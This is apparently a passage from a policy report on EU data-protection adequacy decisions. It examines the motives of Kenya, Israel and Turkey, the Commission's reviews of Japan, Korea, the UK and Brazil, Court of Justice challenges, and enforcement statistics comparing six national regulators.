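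Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's data commissioner, made the economic case a month later in Venice. Her office's press release, *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (ODPC, 2024), lists higher exports, a better balance of payments, foreign investment and jobs for young people as benefits. In an interview later that year, reported in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*, she said a decision would raise awareness of data protection in Africa, "but most importantly" would create business opportunities. She thought the Act mirrored the GDPR so closely that few gaps needed attention, and hoped for a decision by mid-2025.

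The technical talks took more than a year longer than that. On 16 November 2026 Kassait and Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, announced that the talks had concluded. *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) presented the arrangement as the first of its kind between the EU and an African country. *Kenya Nears EU Data Agreement for Outsourcing Ambitions* (Musoba, 2026) quotes their hope that it could "unlock investment opportunities in Business Process Outsourcing and digital services exports". Šimek had used exactly those words in Nairobi two and a half years earlier, so the best-known recent statement of what Kenya hopes to gain repeats an EU diplomat's pitch. Kassait's own speeches suggest she agreed with it, but the phrase is poor evidence of what Kenyans would have said unprompted.

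The 2019 and 2024 statements probably differ largely because they were made to different audiences. Kassait was speaking in Venice on a panel about data protection and economic development, while Duale was addressing politicians who were tired of nuisance calls. Press releases for foreigners overstate foreign motives, and parliamentary speeches may understate them, since few politicians want to tell voters that a law was written for a foreign company such as Amazon. Cabinet papers would help, but they too record the reasons ministers were willing to put on file.

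A government's choice between conflicting aims is better evidence of its motive than a speech. In November 2020, when no adequacy talks were under way, the Kenyan government ignored its own privacy law to issue identity cards. If it faced a similar choice now, with a European adequacy decision pending, its response would show how much it values that decision.

When the talks ended, neither side announced an effective date or estimated the jobs or export revenue that might follow, according to Musoba. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) calls Kassait the outgoing commissioner, which fits the single six-year term in the bill. Her successor will run the regulator whose effectiveness the Commission must judge. The talks are also part of a larger bargain. The European Commission reported that at a meeting on 23 and 24 November, the two sides discussed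 fibre connections for 3,000 schools, health centres and digital hubs, and shared computing power for Kenyan start-ups. A Kenyan minister who supports adequacy may have any of these in mind.

### Israel and Turkey

Israel's case is simpler because the government was trying to keep a benefit it already had. The Commission had recognised Israel in 2011 and was reassessing that decision in October 2022, when the Israeli government issued a draft decision declaring its Privacy Protection Authority independent in using its legal powers. In *Data transfer theater*, an opinion article, the privacy lawyer Tene says the declaration was meant to satisfy the Commission. The declaration did not change the statute, and the authority remained part of the justice ministry.

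The timing and the text point to the same motive, about as clearly as public documents can. The declaration came during a review, addressed a point that the EU cares about and required little of the government. It may still have described the facts fairly. Tene notes that a decade earlier the Commission had accepted Israel's argument that the authority was independent in practice. Tene explains that politicians could not direct it and that the attorney general, who could, held a highly independent office whose occupants had since indicted a sitting prime minister. Israeli officials had also argued at the time that their legal system could accommodate an agency with full independence or strong enforcement powers, but not both.

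Tene also applied the word "theater" to the United States, where President Biden was about to sign an order giving Europeans a way to challenge American surveillance. He doubted that EU member states met the same standards themselves, and wrote that some European regulators owe their appointments to party politics. He questioned the EU's demands as much as the two governments' sincerity. A government that thinks those demands are unfair has less reason to do more than the minimum needed to meet them.

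Turkey passed its data protection law for a different reason, to get visa-free travel to the EU for its citizens. In 2013 the EU offered this if Turkey met 72 conditions, including a data protection law in line with European standards. On 18 March 2016, as part of a deal to reduce migration to Greece, EU leaders agreed to lift the visa requirement by the end of June if Turkey met the remaining conditions. The Turkish parliament adopted the law six days later, on 24 March.

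The bill had reached parliament in January, so the March deal cannot have produced it, although the visa talks had been running for more than two years by then. Turkey, like Kenya, had also written a right to data protection into its constitution in 2010. But the law left out the parts that would have constrained the government itself, which suggests something about its priorities. In May 2016 the Commission listed data protection among the conditions that Turkey had not yet met. It wanted an authority able to act independently and a law that covered the police and other law enforcement agencies. The June deadline passed and the visa requirement remained.

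Such omissions fit the prediction of Downs and colleagues that states will evade the demanding parts of a bargain. The Commission noticed them and withheld the reward, but it still did not get the law it had asked for.

### Coerced or chosen

Critics of the EU argue that none of these governments chose freely. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose Center for Data Innovation has long opposed the GDPR, makes this case in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (January 2026), which calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". ITIF argues that poorer countries adopt rules they had no part in writing because the EU is too large a market to lose, restricts data transfers to countries it has not approved, and alone decides which countries to approve. It cites a study in which countries with adequacy decisions,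 the EU's form of approval, gained up to 14% in digital trade, and concludes that countries without them fall further behind.

Kenya is one of ITIF's main examples. ITIF reports that the EU supported the Kenyan bill and then praised the Act as a model, but had still not granted Kenya adequacy years later. It adds that Kenya could have used the African Union's own data protection convention instead. That convention did not enter into force until 2023. In ITIF's view, the GDPR-style law ended a relaxed approach under which Kenyan technology had flourished.

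EU leaders describe the spread of EU-style laws as the voluntary adoption of European values. Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, rejects the charge of imperialism, arguing that the EU regulates its own market and others are free to stay out of that market. ITIF responds by citing a 2022 speech in which Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, said the EU's strength lay in its economic power and its capacity to use that power to influence the world.

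The Kenyan record supports neither account fully. Members of parliament spent most of their debate on Kenyan grievances, and the constitution had required a law since 2010, which is hard to reconcile with compulsion from Brussels. In 2019 the government and Amazon both said that the Act would attract investors rather than burden investment. ITIF's investment figures for Kenya stop in 2018, before parliament passed the Act, so they cannot show which side was right. Its complaint that the EU reserves adequacy decisions for major trading partners also soon became less convincing, because Brazil obtained a decision that same month and Kenya finished its technical talks in November.

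But a law can be popular at home and still follow a foreign model. Kenyan voters wanted an end to scam calls and leaked bank balances, but addressing those complaints did not require a close copy of the GDPR, with registration of data controllers and a regulator that the treasury would struggle to fund. ITIF cites the regulator's estimate that it lacked 76% of the resources it needed under its 2022 to 2025 plan. The EU probably influenced the content of the Act more than the decision to pass one.

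Much of the dispute is about what counts as coercion. A threat leaves a country worse off if it refuses, and an offer does not. By that test an EU adequacy decision is mostly an offer, because the EU has restricted data transfers since 1995 and companies in a country that declines can still use standard contracts. But a country that refuses can become worse off when a competitor accepts. If the Philippines won an adequacy decision and Kenya did not, Kenyan call centres would lose European customers even though nobody had threatened Kenya.

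### Trade deals that pull the other way

The United States has used access to its market to obtain the opposite kind of promise. Under a trade agreement framework that the White House published in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection under Indonesian law, and the United States set its tariff on Indonesian goods at 19%, down from a threatened 32%. Indonesia's 2022 data protection act allows transfers to countries whose protection equals or exceeds its own. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Indonesia made the commitment before any of its regulators had assessed whether US protection met that standard. Indonesian ministers later said that transfers would remain subject to Indonesian law.

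Malaysia accepted broader limits on its future rules in an agreement signed in October 2025. It promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, to avoid measures that discriminate against American digital services, and to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would jeopardise essential US interests. Like Indonesia, Argentina agreed to recognise the United States as an adequate destination for personal data, in a framework published in November 2025.

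These deals look more like threats than the EU's offer does, because partners that refused faced higher tariffs than before. The threat became less certain in February 2026, the month Indonesia signed its full agreement, when the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers statute behind those tariffs did not authorise them. The administration could still impose tariffs under other laws, so partners may think it wise to keep their promises.

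The trade deals show motive more openly than privacy statutes do, because they state the tariff and the digital promise in the same document. They also put Argentina in an awkward position. It holds an EU adequacy decision, and the Commission has to consider whether data can pass from an approved country to one with weaker protection. If Argentina in practice recognised the whole United States as adequate, a European company's customer records could pass through Buenos Aires to an American firm outside the Data Privacy Framework, and so outside the EU's approval. Argentina's regulator would then have to choose whether to enforce the promise to the United States or the one to the EU.

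## What the European Commission finds when it reviews countries it has approved

The Commission approved Argentina with an adequacy decision in June 2003, when the country's data protection act was less than three years old. Its regulator had issued no substantial guidance, taken no enforcement action and imposed no sanctions, according to Ombiro in *Should the EU's adequacy criteria for international data transfers be changed?*. The Commission later considered Burkina Faso, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia but adopted no decision for any of them. One reason cited was a lack of rulings by which to judge how well their regulators worked.

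*EU adequacy assessments* (Mc Cullagh, 2025), from which Ombiro takes these cases, examines successful and unsuccessful assessments under the 1995 directive and the GDPR. Mc Cullagh concludes that the Commission used to consider trade and therefore approved some countries that fell short of EU standards. The criteria have since become stricter, but Mc Cullagh thinks the Commission still applies them inconsistently.

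Trade cannot explain every case. Morocco trades far more with the EU than Uruguay does, yet Uruguay obtained a decision in 2012, four years after passing its law. Stricter standards also cannot explain why Uruguay succeeded where the others failed. The Commission publishes its reasons when it approves a country, but not when an application lapses, so outsiders can study only the approvals in detail.

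### Independence in law and in practice

A country needs an independent regulator to be found adequate. Political scientists distinguish between formal and actual independence. Formal independence consists of protections granted by law, such as a fixed term for the head of the regulator, limits on dismissal and a separate budget. Actual independence is how freely the regulator runs its daily work. A parliament can create only formal independence by redrafting a law.

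Research that Ombiro cites found that regulators with more formal independence tend to have more actual independence. Reading the statute is therefore a sensible start, but it can mislead in a particular country. The Commission may have made the opposite mistake with Israel, when it accepted that the country's authority was independent in practice although it belonged to the justice ministry.

Ombiro's main example is South Korea. The Commission examined how the Korean regulator's members take office, how they can lose it, their conflicts of interest, their budget and their powers. Ombiro argues that it paid too little attention to two signs of actual independence: a regulator's age and its place in the state. Korea had concentrated supervision in one body, the Personal Information Protection Commission, only in August 2020, sixteen months before the EU's decision. That body sits under the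 prime minister, which creates a risk of "anticipatory obedience", where officials avoid decisions that their superiors would dislike without anyone having to ask. (Some regulators prefer to sit inside a ministry because companies then take them more seriously.)

The Commission relied on its reading of the statute, but the regulator it approved in Korea has since been active, fining Google and Meta. Fines on American companies are weak evidence that a regulator can stand up to its own prime minister, though, and decisions against ministries or the police would be a better test. Ombiro wants the European Data Protection Board to add empirical criteria like these to its guidance on adequacy, and suspects that the Commission has been reluctant to demand more abroad because some EU countries struggle to keep their own regulators independent.

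### Japan's Supplementary Rules

The Commission's reviews are the main official evidence on whether the countries it has approved apply their rules. The review of Japan is especially useful because Japan made promises that covered only Europeans' data.

Japan's general privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, dates from 2003. A major reform took effect in 2017 but left gaps with the GDPR. Instead of amending the act again, the Japanese regulator adopted a short set of Supplementary Rules in June 2018. They bind Japanese businesses that receive personal data from the EU under the adequacy decision, and both the regulator and the Japanese courts can enforce them. Personal data transferred from the EU therefore had stronger legal protection in Japan than personal data collected there.

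| Rule | What it added for data from the EU | Position since April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership count as sensitive data | Still for EU data only |
| 2 | People have rights even over data due for deletion within six months | Part of the general act |
| 3 | The recipient must keep to the purpose for which it received the data | Still for EU data only |
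| 4 | Consent to a transfer out of Japan must be informed, and transfers without consent face tighter limits | The consent requirement is part of the general act; the tighter limits are for EU data only |
| 5 | Data count as anonymous only if nobody can reverse the process | Still for EU data only |
| Added in 2023 | Companies may use pseudonymised data only for statistics | For EU data only |

Rule 2 is the clearest case of a protection for foreigners being extended to everyone. Suppose a shop records customers' calls and deletes the recordings after five months. Under the old act, a Japanese caller had no right to hear the recording, because the act's rights did not cover data kept for such a short time. Rule 2 gave that right to people whose data came from the EU. Parliament amended the act in 2020 to give everyone the right from April 2022, and the regulator then revoked Rule 2.

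The same amendment wrote the consent part of Rule 4 into the act and extended it to everyone's data. That part had required companies to name the country to which they would send a European's data. Companies must now also describe the country's privacy laws and the recipient's safeguards.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) credits the adequacy decision with contributing to this convergence. This is plausible, since the new provisions closely follow the wording of the Supplementary Rules. But the 2020 amendment also came out of the Japanese regulator's three-yearly review of the act, so Japan would probably have changed its law in some way regardless.

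### What the Japanese review found

The Commission adopted its decision on Japan in January 2019 and planned to review it every two years. Officials from both sides held the review meeting in October 2021, 33 months after the decision, and the Commission published its report in April 2023, after 50 months. Japan's regulator, defence ministry, national police and two other ministries attended the meeting. Three people from the Austrian and Bavarian data protection authorities represented the European Data Protection Board. The Commission also consulted public sources and local experts, but it received no information from EU member states.

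The reviewers were good at comparing legal texts. Japan's 2020 amendment had created lighter rules for pseudonymised data. These are data from which a company has removed names and other identifiers, though it often keeps the means to restore them. Companies could use such data for new purposes without consent and did not have to report leaks. Japanese officials explained that parliament had essentially meant to allow statistical work, such as finding trends in sales, but the act contained no such limit. After further talks, the regulator added a Supplementary Rule that allows only statistical uses and forbids companies to base decisions about an individual on the results. It adopted the rule on 15 March 2023, nineteen days before the Commission published its favourable report.

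The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) found that the Japanese regulator had relied more on guidance and advice than on binding orders. The regulator had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations into them on its own initiative.

An absence of complaints is weak evidence that companies are complying. If a hotel in Kyoto passed a German guest's booking to an advertiser, she would probably never find out. If she did, she would need to know that the Supplementary Rules existed and then contact a helpline whose web page said it was available in "Japanese only", although officials explained that callers could in principle get help in English. Companies might also break the rules without knowing it. The Supplementary Rules bar them from sending European data abroad on the basis of a certificate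 from an Asia-Pacific privacy scheme, but the regulator's guidelines on transfers did not explain this.

More than four years after the decision, no authority had used the Supplementary Rules against anyone, although they were binding law. By that measure they were close to symbolic. Companies, particularly large exporters with legal departments, may still have followed them, but nobody had checked.

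The Commission responded by asking for checks. At the 2021 meeting, the Japanese regulator had announced that it was considering random checks of companies that receive European data. Seventeen months later the Commission was still welcoming the idea, which it called "very important" for detecting violations, but it set no deadline and did not make the checks a condition. In the same report it concluded that Japan remained adequate despite this gap and that reviews every four years would be enough.

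### South Korea, July 2026

The Commission took longer to review South Korea. It adopted the decision in December 2021 with a three-year review cycle, met Korean officials in October 2025 and reported on 23 July 2026, four years and seven months after approval. The report proposes a four-year cycle. Both first reviews took longer than four years, so the change will make little difference unless the Commission keeps to the new timetable more closely than it kept to the old ones.

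Korea had also adopted Supplementary Rules, and its parliament amended its general law, the Personal Information Protection Act, in 2023 and 2025. The European Commission's *The functioning of the adequacy decision for the Republic of Korea* (2026) lists the parts of the Rules whose protections the Act now extends to everyone: Rule 2, which limits the transfer of data onwards to other recipients; Rule 4, which narrows an exemption for pseudonymised data; and the first part of Rule 5, on when the regulator may order a company to correct its conduct. The regulator will revoke these parts. The remaining rules still apply, including limits on using European data for new purposes and a duty to notify people when a company obtains their data from someone else.

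Korea's enforcement record looked much better than Japan's. The Commission found that the regulator had actively enforced the act, citing the Google and Meta fines, investigations of transfers abroad by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the shopping site AliExpress, and sanctions under the new provisions on transfers and pseudonymised data. These last cases suggest why it matters that a rule becomes part of general law. Few people are in a position to complain about breaches of a rule that protects only distant Europeans. Extending the rule to Koreans adds millions of potential complainants who follow local news and can write to the regulator in their own language.

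The Commission encouraged the Korean regulator to carry out random checks on compliance with the rules that still cover only European data. It had used almost the same words about Japan's equivalent rules three years earlier. Its short report gives no count of complaints or investigations under the Korean rules.

In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted a statement on the review. The statement deals mainly with the amendments to Korean law, according to the Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*. The Board welcomed new rights, such as the rights to withdraw consent and to refuse some automated decisions, and the regulator's stronger powers to impose sanctions. It also agreed to the four-year cycle. Four of the Board's representatives had sat on the EU's delegation for the review.

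### Where the reviewers' information comes from

In each review, the Commission read laws and guidelines, sent questions, held one formal meeting and asked for clarifications, but did not inspect companies. It also approached stakeholders and used public sources, but most of what it knew about how the Supplementary Rules were applied came from the authorities responsible for applying them. In Korea's case, only the regulator and the internet security agency took part. The regulator gathered input from other Korean institutions, so the EU's questions about police and intelligence access also went largely through it.

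Information from the reviewed government can be useful. The most damaging fact in the Japanese review, that no investigation had taken place, came from the Japanese regulator itself. But a regulator that has never checked how any company handles European data cannot tell the Commission whether companies comply, however honest its officials are.

The Commission also has reasons to want a favourable result, since it negotiates trade agreements and made the original decision. When it published the draft decision for Korea in 2021, it presented free data flows as support for a trade relationship worth nearly €90 billion, according to EU Reporter. Both reviews describe adequacy as adding to the benefits of a trade agreement. The EU and Korea finished negotiating a digital trade agreement in March 2025. That September, the EU's justice commissioner announced in Seoul that Korea now recognised European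 data protection as equivalent to its own. The review meeting took place a month later, when an unfavourable finding would have embarrassed both sides.

The Commission may have reached the right conclusions, since an interest in the outcome does not prove bias and both countries did strengthen their laws. But its reviews are weakened by the fact that it would have had trouble reaching any other conclusion from the evidence it had collected.

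### The eleven older decisions and Brazil

The reviews of Japan and Korea were thorough compared with what most approved countries had experienced. In January 2024, the Commission confirmed the eleven decisions made under the 1995 directive, some of them more than twenty years old. This was its first joint review of those decisions, which the GDPR had called for by May 2020. The Commission pointed to new laws and stronger regulators in many of the countries. It advised several governments, including those of Argentina, Canada and Israel, to write into statute protections that existed only in regulations, guidance or case law. Israel had adopted special regulations in 2023 for data received from Europe, much as Japan had.

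Brazil's approval in January 2026 followed a fuller examination than Argentina had faced in 2003. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on the draft was generally positive, but the Board asked the Commission to clarify or monitor several points, according to the National Law Review. One was whether Brazilian organisations carry out proper assessments before they start risky processing. Another was an exception for "commercial and industrial secrecy", which could let a company withhold information from individuals and the regulator. For example, a bank might cite a trade secret when a customer asks how it used her data to refuse a loan. The Board also wanted clearer rules on sending Europeans' data onwards from Brazil.

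The concerns about the risk assessments and the secrecy exception both depend on what Brazilian organisations and the regulator do from now on, so the Commission will have to settle them in its first periodic review.

### The United Kingdom's renewal

The UK's adequacy decisions are the only ones in the table of holders that expire unless the Commission renews them. The others, such as Japan's, stay in force unless the Commission acts to remove them. When the Commission adopted the UK decisions in June 2021, it set an end date of June 2025 because the UK had left the EU and could change its copy of the GDPR.

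Karen Mc Cullagh describes the effect on British politics in *EU–UK Data Adequacy Decisions Renewed* (2026). In October 2024, a House of Lords committee warned the government of the harm to trade, the health service and policing if the decisions lapsed. It urged ministers to make renewal their most urgent data protection priority, and they agreed. Parliament still passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025, which loosened several rules. The Commission extended the old decisions until December of that year while it examined the new act.

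The Commission's 2021 decision approving Britain under the GDPR did not cover data used for immigration control, because British law let officials deny people access to their files if disclosure might harm that work. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, and a group representing EU citizens in Britain successfully challenged this exemption in the English courts. The government amended it in 2022 and again in 2024, requiring officials to assess each case and apply a test of proportionality. The renewed decision covers immigration data. This is a rare documented example of the EU withholding part of its approval until a government changed a rule, although English judges, not the Commission, ordered the change.

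The Commission published its draft renewal of the UK adequacy decision in July 2025. Delli Santi's *Analysis of the Draft UK Adequacy Decision* (2025), written for the Open Rights Group, disputed the Commission's reasoning on almost every point.

One dispute is about a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests", which allows organisations to process data for listed purposes, such as detecting crime, without weighing the interests of the person concerned. The Commission said in its draft that the list covers only public objectives, so companies cannot rely on it for commercial purposes. Delli Santi objected that a data broker could use the crime purpose to sell people's files to the police. It is uncertain whether a British court would allow this, and the Commission's answer holds only if it would not.

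A second dispute is about the regulator's independence. The 2025 act replaces the Information Commissioner with a board called the Information Commission. The European Commission was satisfied because the chair has the same protection against dismissal as the commissioner did. Delli Santi pointed out that ministers can change the chair's pay and dismiss the other non-executive members without asking parliament. As evidence of how the government uses such powers, he cited its removal of the competition regulator's chair, which he attributed to the chair not doing enough to promote economic growth. The government afterwards obtained commitments to support growth from other regulators, including a promise from the data regulator to relax enforcement of the rules on cookie consent.

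This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about data brokers because it concerns actual events. The European Commission compared the dismissal clauses of two statutes, whereas Delli Santi looked at how ministers and regulators had behaved under similar clauses.

The two sides also interpreted the regulator's record differently. The Commission cited the roughly 40,000 complaints the regulator handled each year and the measures it had taken since 2021, including twelve fines. Delli Santi accepted the figures but complained that the Commission had not asked whether they were rising or falling. He argued, citing work by the Cambridge lawyer David Erdos, that almost every kind of enforcement had fallen sharply.

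In October 2025, the European Data Protection Board found the British framework broadly compliant but asked the Commission to monitor it. Agence Europe's *EDPB finds new UK data protection framework compliant* mentions ministers' new powers to change the rules on transfers abroad and the weakness of Britain's own test for approving other countries. The Board also asked the Commission to monitor the changes at the regulator and the looser rules on automated decisions.

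The Commission renewed both decisions on 19 December 2025. They run until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. As with Japan and Korea, the Commission responded to its examiners' doubts by promising to monitor the country rather than delaying the benefit.

### The Court of Justice as an outside check

Only the EU's courts can overrule the Commission on adequacy, and they have no stake in trade. But they can rule only when somebody brings a case, and both successful challenges began with complaints by the same person, Max Schrems.

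In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how extensively the United States collected data from internet companies. Max Schrems asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook's Irish company from sending his data to the United States. The authority refused because it considered itself bound by the Commission's 2000 decision approving transfers under the Safe Harbor scheme. The Irish High Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which held in 2015 that a national authority must examine such a complaint even when an adequacy decision exists, though only the Court can declare that decision invalid.

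The Court of Justice then struck down the Commission's Safe Harbor decision. It found that the Commission had not established that American law and practice protected Europeans sufficiently, and that people had no legal remedy against American agencies. It added that a scheme in which companies certify themselves needs effective ways to detect and punish violations. By then, researchers had been reporting false claims of Safe Harbor membership for years.

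Schrems reformulated his complaint, and in July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield, the four-year-old successor to Safe Harbor, which had lasted fifteen years. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary. It also found that the State Department ombudsperson appointed to hear Europeans' complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies and was not a proper substitute for a court. The ruling took effect immediately.

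Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, within weeks of its adoption in July 2023. He argued that the new Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, was not independent, and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, upheld the Commission's decision on 3 September 2025, as Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. It found enough safeguards for the independence of the review court's judges, and held that court supervision after collection was sufficient. Latombe's appeal is pending before the Court of Justice.

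The General Court judged the decision by the facts of July 2023. It said that if American law changed later, the Commission would have to suspend, amend or repeal the decision. The US Supreme Court has since changed American law by removing FTC members' protection against dismissal in Trump v. Slaughter.

Because its method relies on formal independence, the Commission should at least react when a country abolishes that independence. So far it has accepted the American assurance that the FTC will keep working as before. That argument rests on the FTC's independence in practice, and no court has yet examined it.

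Latombe's appeal may not settle this, since an appeal court normally reviews the lower court's judgment, not later events. A new case would need a new complainant. The successful challenges to adequacy decisions have all concerned surveillance by the United States, where Snowden's documents gave Schrems grounds for his complaint. A European who suspected a company in Tokyo of ignoring the Supplementary Rules could complain to a national authority and go to a national court, as Schrems did, but no such case has reached the EU's Court of Justice.

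## What national data regulators have actually enforced

The regulators that the European Commission relied on in its reviews publish yearly counts of complaints, orders and fines, as do many regulators elsewhere. Each regulator chooses its own definitions and has an interest in looking busy, so the counts may overstate enforcement. A low number of fines can also make a regulator look weaker than it is, because data protection authorities seldom fine anyone, even in the EU.

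### The European baseline

On average, about 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to the campaign group noyb, which used the authorities' own figures. The rate was nearly 7% in Slovakia, 0.1% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. noyb wants tougher enforcement, and some of the variation may arise because authorities count cases differently. Even so, a regulator outside the EU that issues fines in 1% of its cases is close to the EU average.

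The value of fines is even less evenly spread. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €1.2 billion in fines across Europe in 2025 and €7.1 billion since 2018. Ireland's authority imposed more than half of the €7.1 billion, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. It issues a handful of very large fines a year, while Spain's authority, which ranks near the top by number of fines, issues hundreds of mostly small ones.

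### Six regulators in their own figures

The table gives recent figures for six countries. A breach report is a notice in which an organisation tells the regulator that it has lost or leaked personal data.

| Country and period | Workload and resources | Cases and orders | Fines | Largest fine so far | Legal maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom, year to March 2026 | 76,743 complaints; 17,431 breach reports; £106.4m spent | 2% of breach reports formally investigated; 2 enforcement notices | 8, totalling £32.4m | £20m (British Airways, 2020) | £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
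| South Korea, 2025 | 447 breach reports; about 31 investigators | 227 cases | 40 large fines, KRW 167.7bn; 125 small ones, KRW 0.6bn | KRW 134.8bn (SK Telecom, 2025) | 3% of turnover; since September 2026, 10% for the worst breaches |
| Japan, year to March 2026 | 19,417 breach reports | 1 order; 2 recommendations; 506 or 649 pieces of guidance | None | None | ¥100m, only for defying an order |
| Brazil, 2025 | 9,629 complaints and petitions from July 2023 to June 2025; 157 staff | No sanction case concluded | None | R$14,400 (2023) | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50m per breach |
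| Kenya, year to June 2025 | 2,071 complaints; 81 breach reports; about 100 staff; KSh 860.3m budget | 101 determinations; 53 enforcement notices | 7 | KSh 5m (Oppo, 2022) | KSh 5m or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
| South Africa, 2021 to August 2026 | More than 3,800 complaints in the past year; an estimated 2,500 breach reports in the year to March 2026 | Notices to the national police commissioner and the standards bureau, among others | 5, totalling R10.7m | R5m (two government departments) | R10m |

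The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued eight fines worth £32.4 million in 2025/26, a strong year by its recent standards. Two of them made up 88% of that sum: £14.47 million for the discussion site Reddit, over children's data, and £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita, after a cyber-attack. The year before, the ICO had issued no enforcement notices under the UK's version of the GDPR, according to Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*. Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *The ICO at a turning point*, caution that the increase may only mean that several investigations happened to finish in the same year.

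Complaints to the ICO also rose, from 42,315 to 76,743 (ICO, *Performance overview*, 2026). The ICO assessed and answered 27% of them within 90 days. The share answered within six months fell from 98% to 70%. The table excludes fines totalling £1.4 million that the ICO issued to ten more organisations under separate rules on nuisance calls and texts.

South Africa has issued few fines partly because of its law, the Protection of Personal Information Act. The regulator must first send an offender an enforcement notice, and it can impose a fine only if the offender does not obey within the time allowed. Its chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, explained this at a briefing in August 2026 (Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026)). The five fines therefore went only to organisations that the regulator believed had ignored a notice. The regulator now wants the power to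 fine as soon as it finds a breach, as European authorities can (Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026)).

Argentina and Turkey show how much the legal maximum fine matters. Argentina's data protection act of 2000 set the maximum at 100,000 pesos, then worth US$100,000 because the government had tied the peso to the dollar. By the end of 2025 it was worth about $70. Argentina's regulator can add up fines when a case involves several breaches, but few companies would change a profitable practice to avoid them. Inflation had destroyed the value of the penalty long before the Commission confirmed Argentina's adequacy decision. Turkey, which has no adequacy decision, raises its maximum every year in line with inflation. The maximum for 2026 is 17.1 million lira, or about $400,000.

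### How the ranking changes with the denominator

Comparing raw numbers of fines favours large countries, so analysts usually divide them by something. The choice of divisor can reverse the result.

Britain issued eight fines for about 69 million people, and Kenya issued seven for about 57 million. Both issued 0.12 fines per million people, so by this measure the two regulators are equally active. Per thousand complaints, however, Britain issued 0.1 fines (8 for 76,700 complaints) and Kenya issued 3.4 (7 for 2,070), which makes Kenya's regulator look more than thirty times as strict.

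The difference comes entirely from the number of complaints. Britons made about 1,100 complaints per million people and Kenyans about 36. Britons may suffer more breaches, but they are also more likely to know that the regulator exists and how to reach it. Measuring fines per complaint therefore makes a well-known regulator look weaker. If complaints to the ICO had stayed at the previous year's level, the same fines would have given it a rate nearly twice as high.

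The order reverses again when fines are compared by value. Kenya's seven fines could have totaled at most KSh 35 million, or about $5,000 per million people. Britain's came to about $600,000 per million people. The next table makes the same comparison for all six countries, averaging South Africa's five fines over five years.

| Country | Value of fines per million people | Fines per million people | Fines per thousand complaints | Fines per thousand breach reports |
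| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | $2.2m | 0.8 | Several bodies share the complaints | 89 |
| United Kingdom | $0.6m | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Kenya | At most $5,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 86 |
| South Africa | $2,000 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

South Korea ranks first in both the value and the number of fines per person, and roughly ties with Kenya in fines per breach report. The value of its fines per person is close to Europe's, which was about €2.30 in 2025. Kenya ranks first in fines per complaint, with 3.4 per thousand. That is well below noyb's EU average of 13 per thousand cases, but above the French and Dutch figures. Britain's 0.1 is below even the Dutch 0.3. Fines per breach report is the least reliable of the four measures, because regulators also fine organisations for offences unrelated to leaks, and a low number of reports may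 only mean that companies hide breaches.

Only Brazil and Japan keep the same position whatever the divisor, since they imposed no fines in the year.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan both wrote Supplementary Rules to win an adequacy decision, but their enforcement records could hardly be less alike.

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, handled 227 investigations and sanctions in 2025. Asia Economy's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times* (2026) lists 40 large fines (called surcharges in Korea) and 125 small administrative fines that averaged about $3,000. In its first year as a unified authority, from August 2020, the regulator imposed a total of KRW 6.97 billion (Jo, in *Personal Information Commission, 106 Sanctions in First Year Since Launch*). Fines in 2025 totaled 24 times that amount.

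Most of the 2025 total came from one decision on 27 August, when the regulator fined SK Telecom, a mobile operator, KRW 134.8 billion after a leak of customers' SIM card data. Without that case, total fines would have fallen from about KRW 60 billion in 2024 to about KRW 33 billion in 2025 instead of rising. On 26 August 2026, the regulator fined four businesses, including the retailer GS Retail, a total of about KRW 13 billion for failing to protect their systems, according to its own notice (PIPC, 2026).

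Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission cannot fine a company for misusing data. It can give guidance, issue a recommendation and then, usually only if the company ignores the recommendation, issue an order. A company that defies the order commits a crime, and a court can fine it up to ¥100 million. In the year to March 2026 the regulator issued one order, against a broker that had supplied names and addresses to members of a fraud group. It had used its emergency powers for the first time in that case (Jiji Press, *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, 2026).

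The two available counts of the regulator's softer measures differ. Jiji Press reported 649 pieces of guidance and advice, while MLex's *Japan privacy regulator highlights law review, fewer breach notifications* (2026) reported 506. Either figure is about one for every thirty to forty breach reports. Guidance to businesses rose from 333 in fiscal 2023 to 395 in fiscal 2024, according to PPC's *FY2024 Annual Report Summary*.

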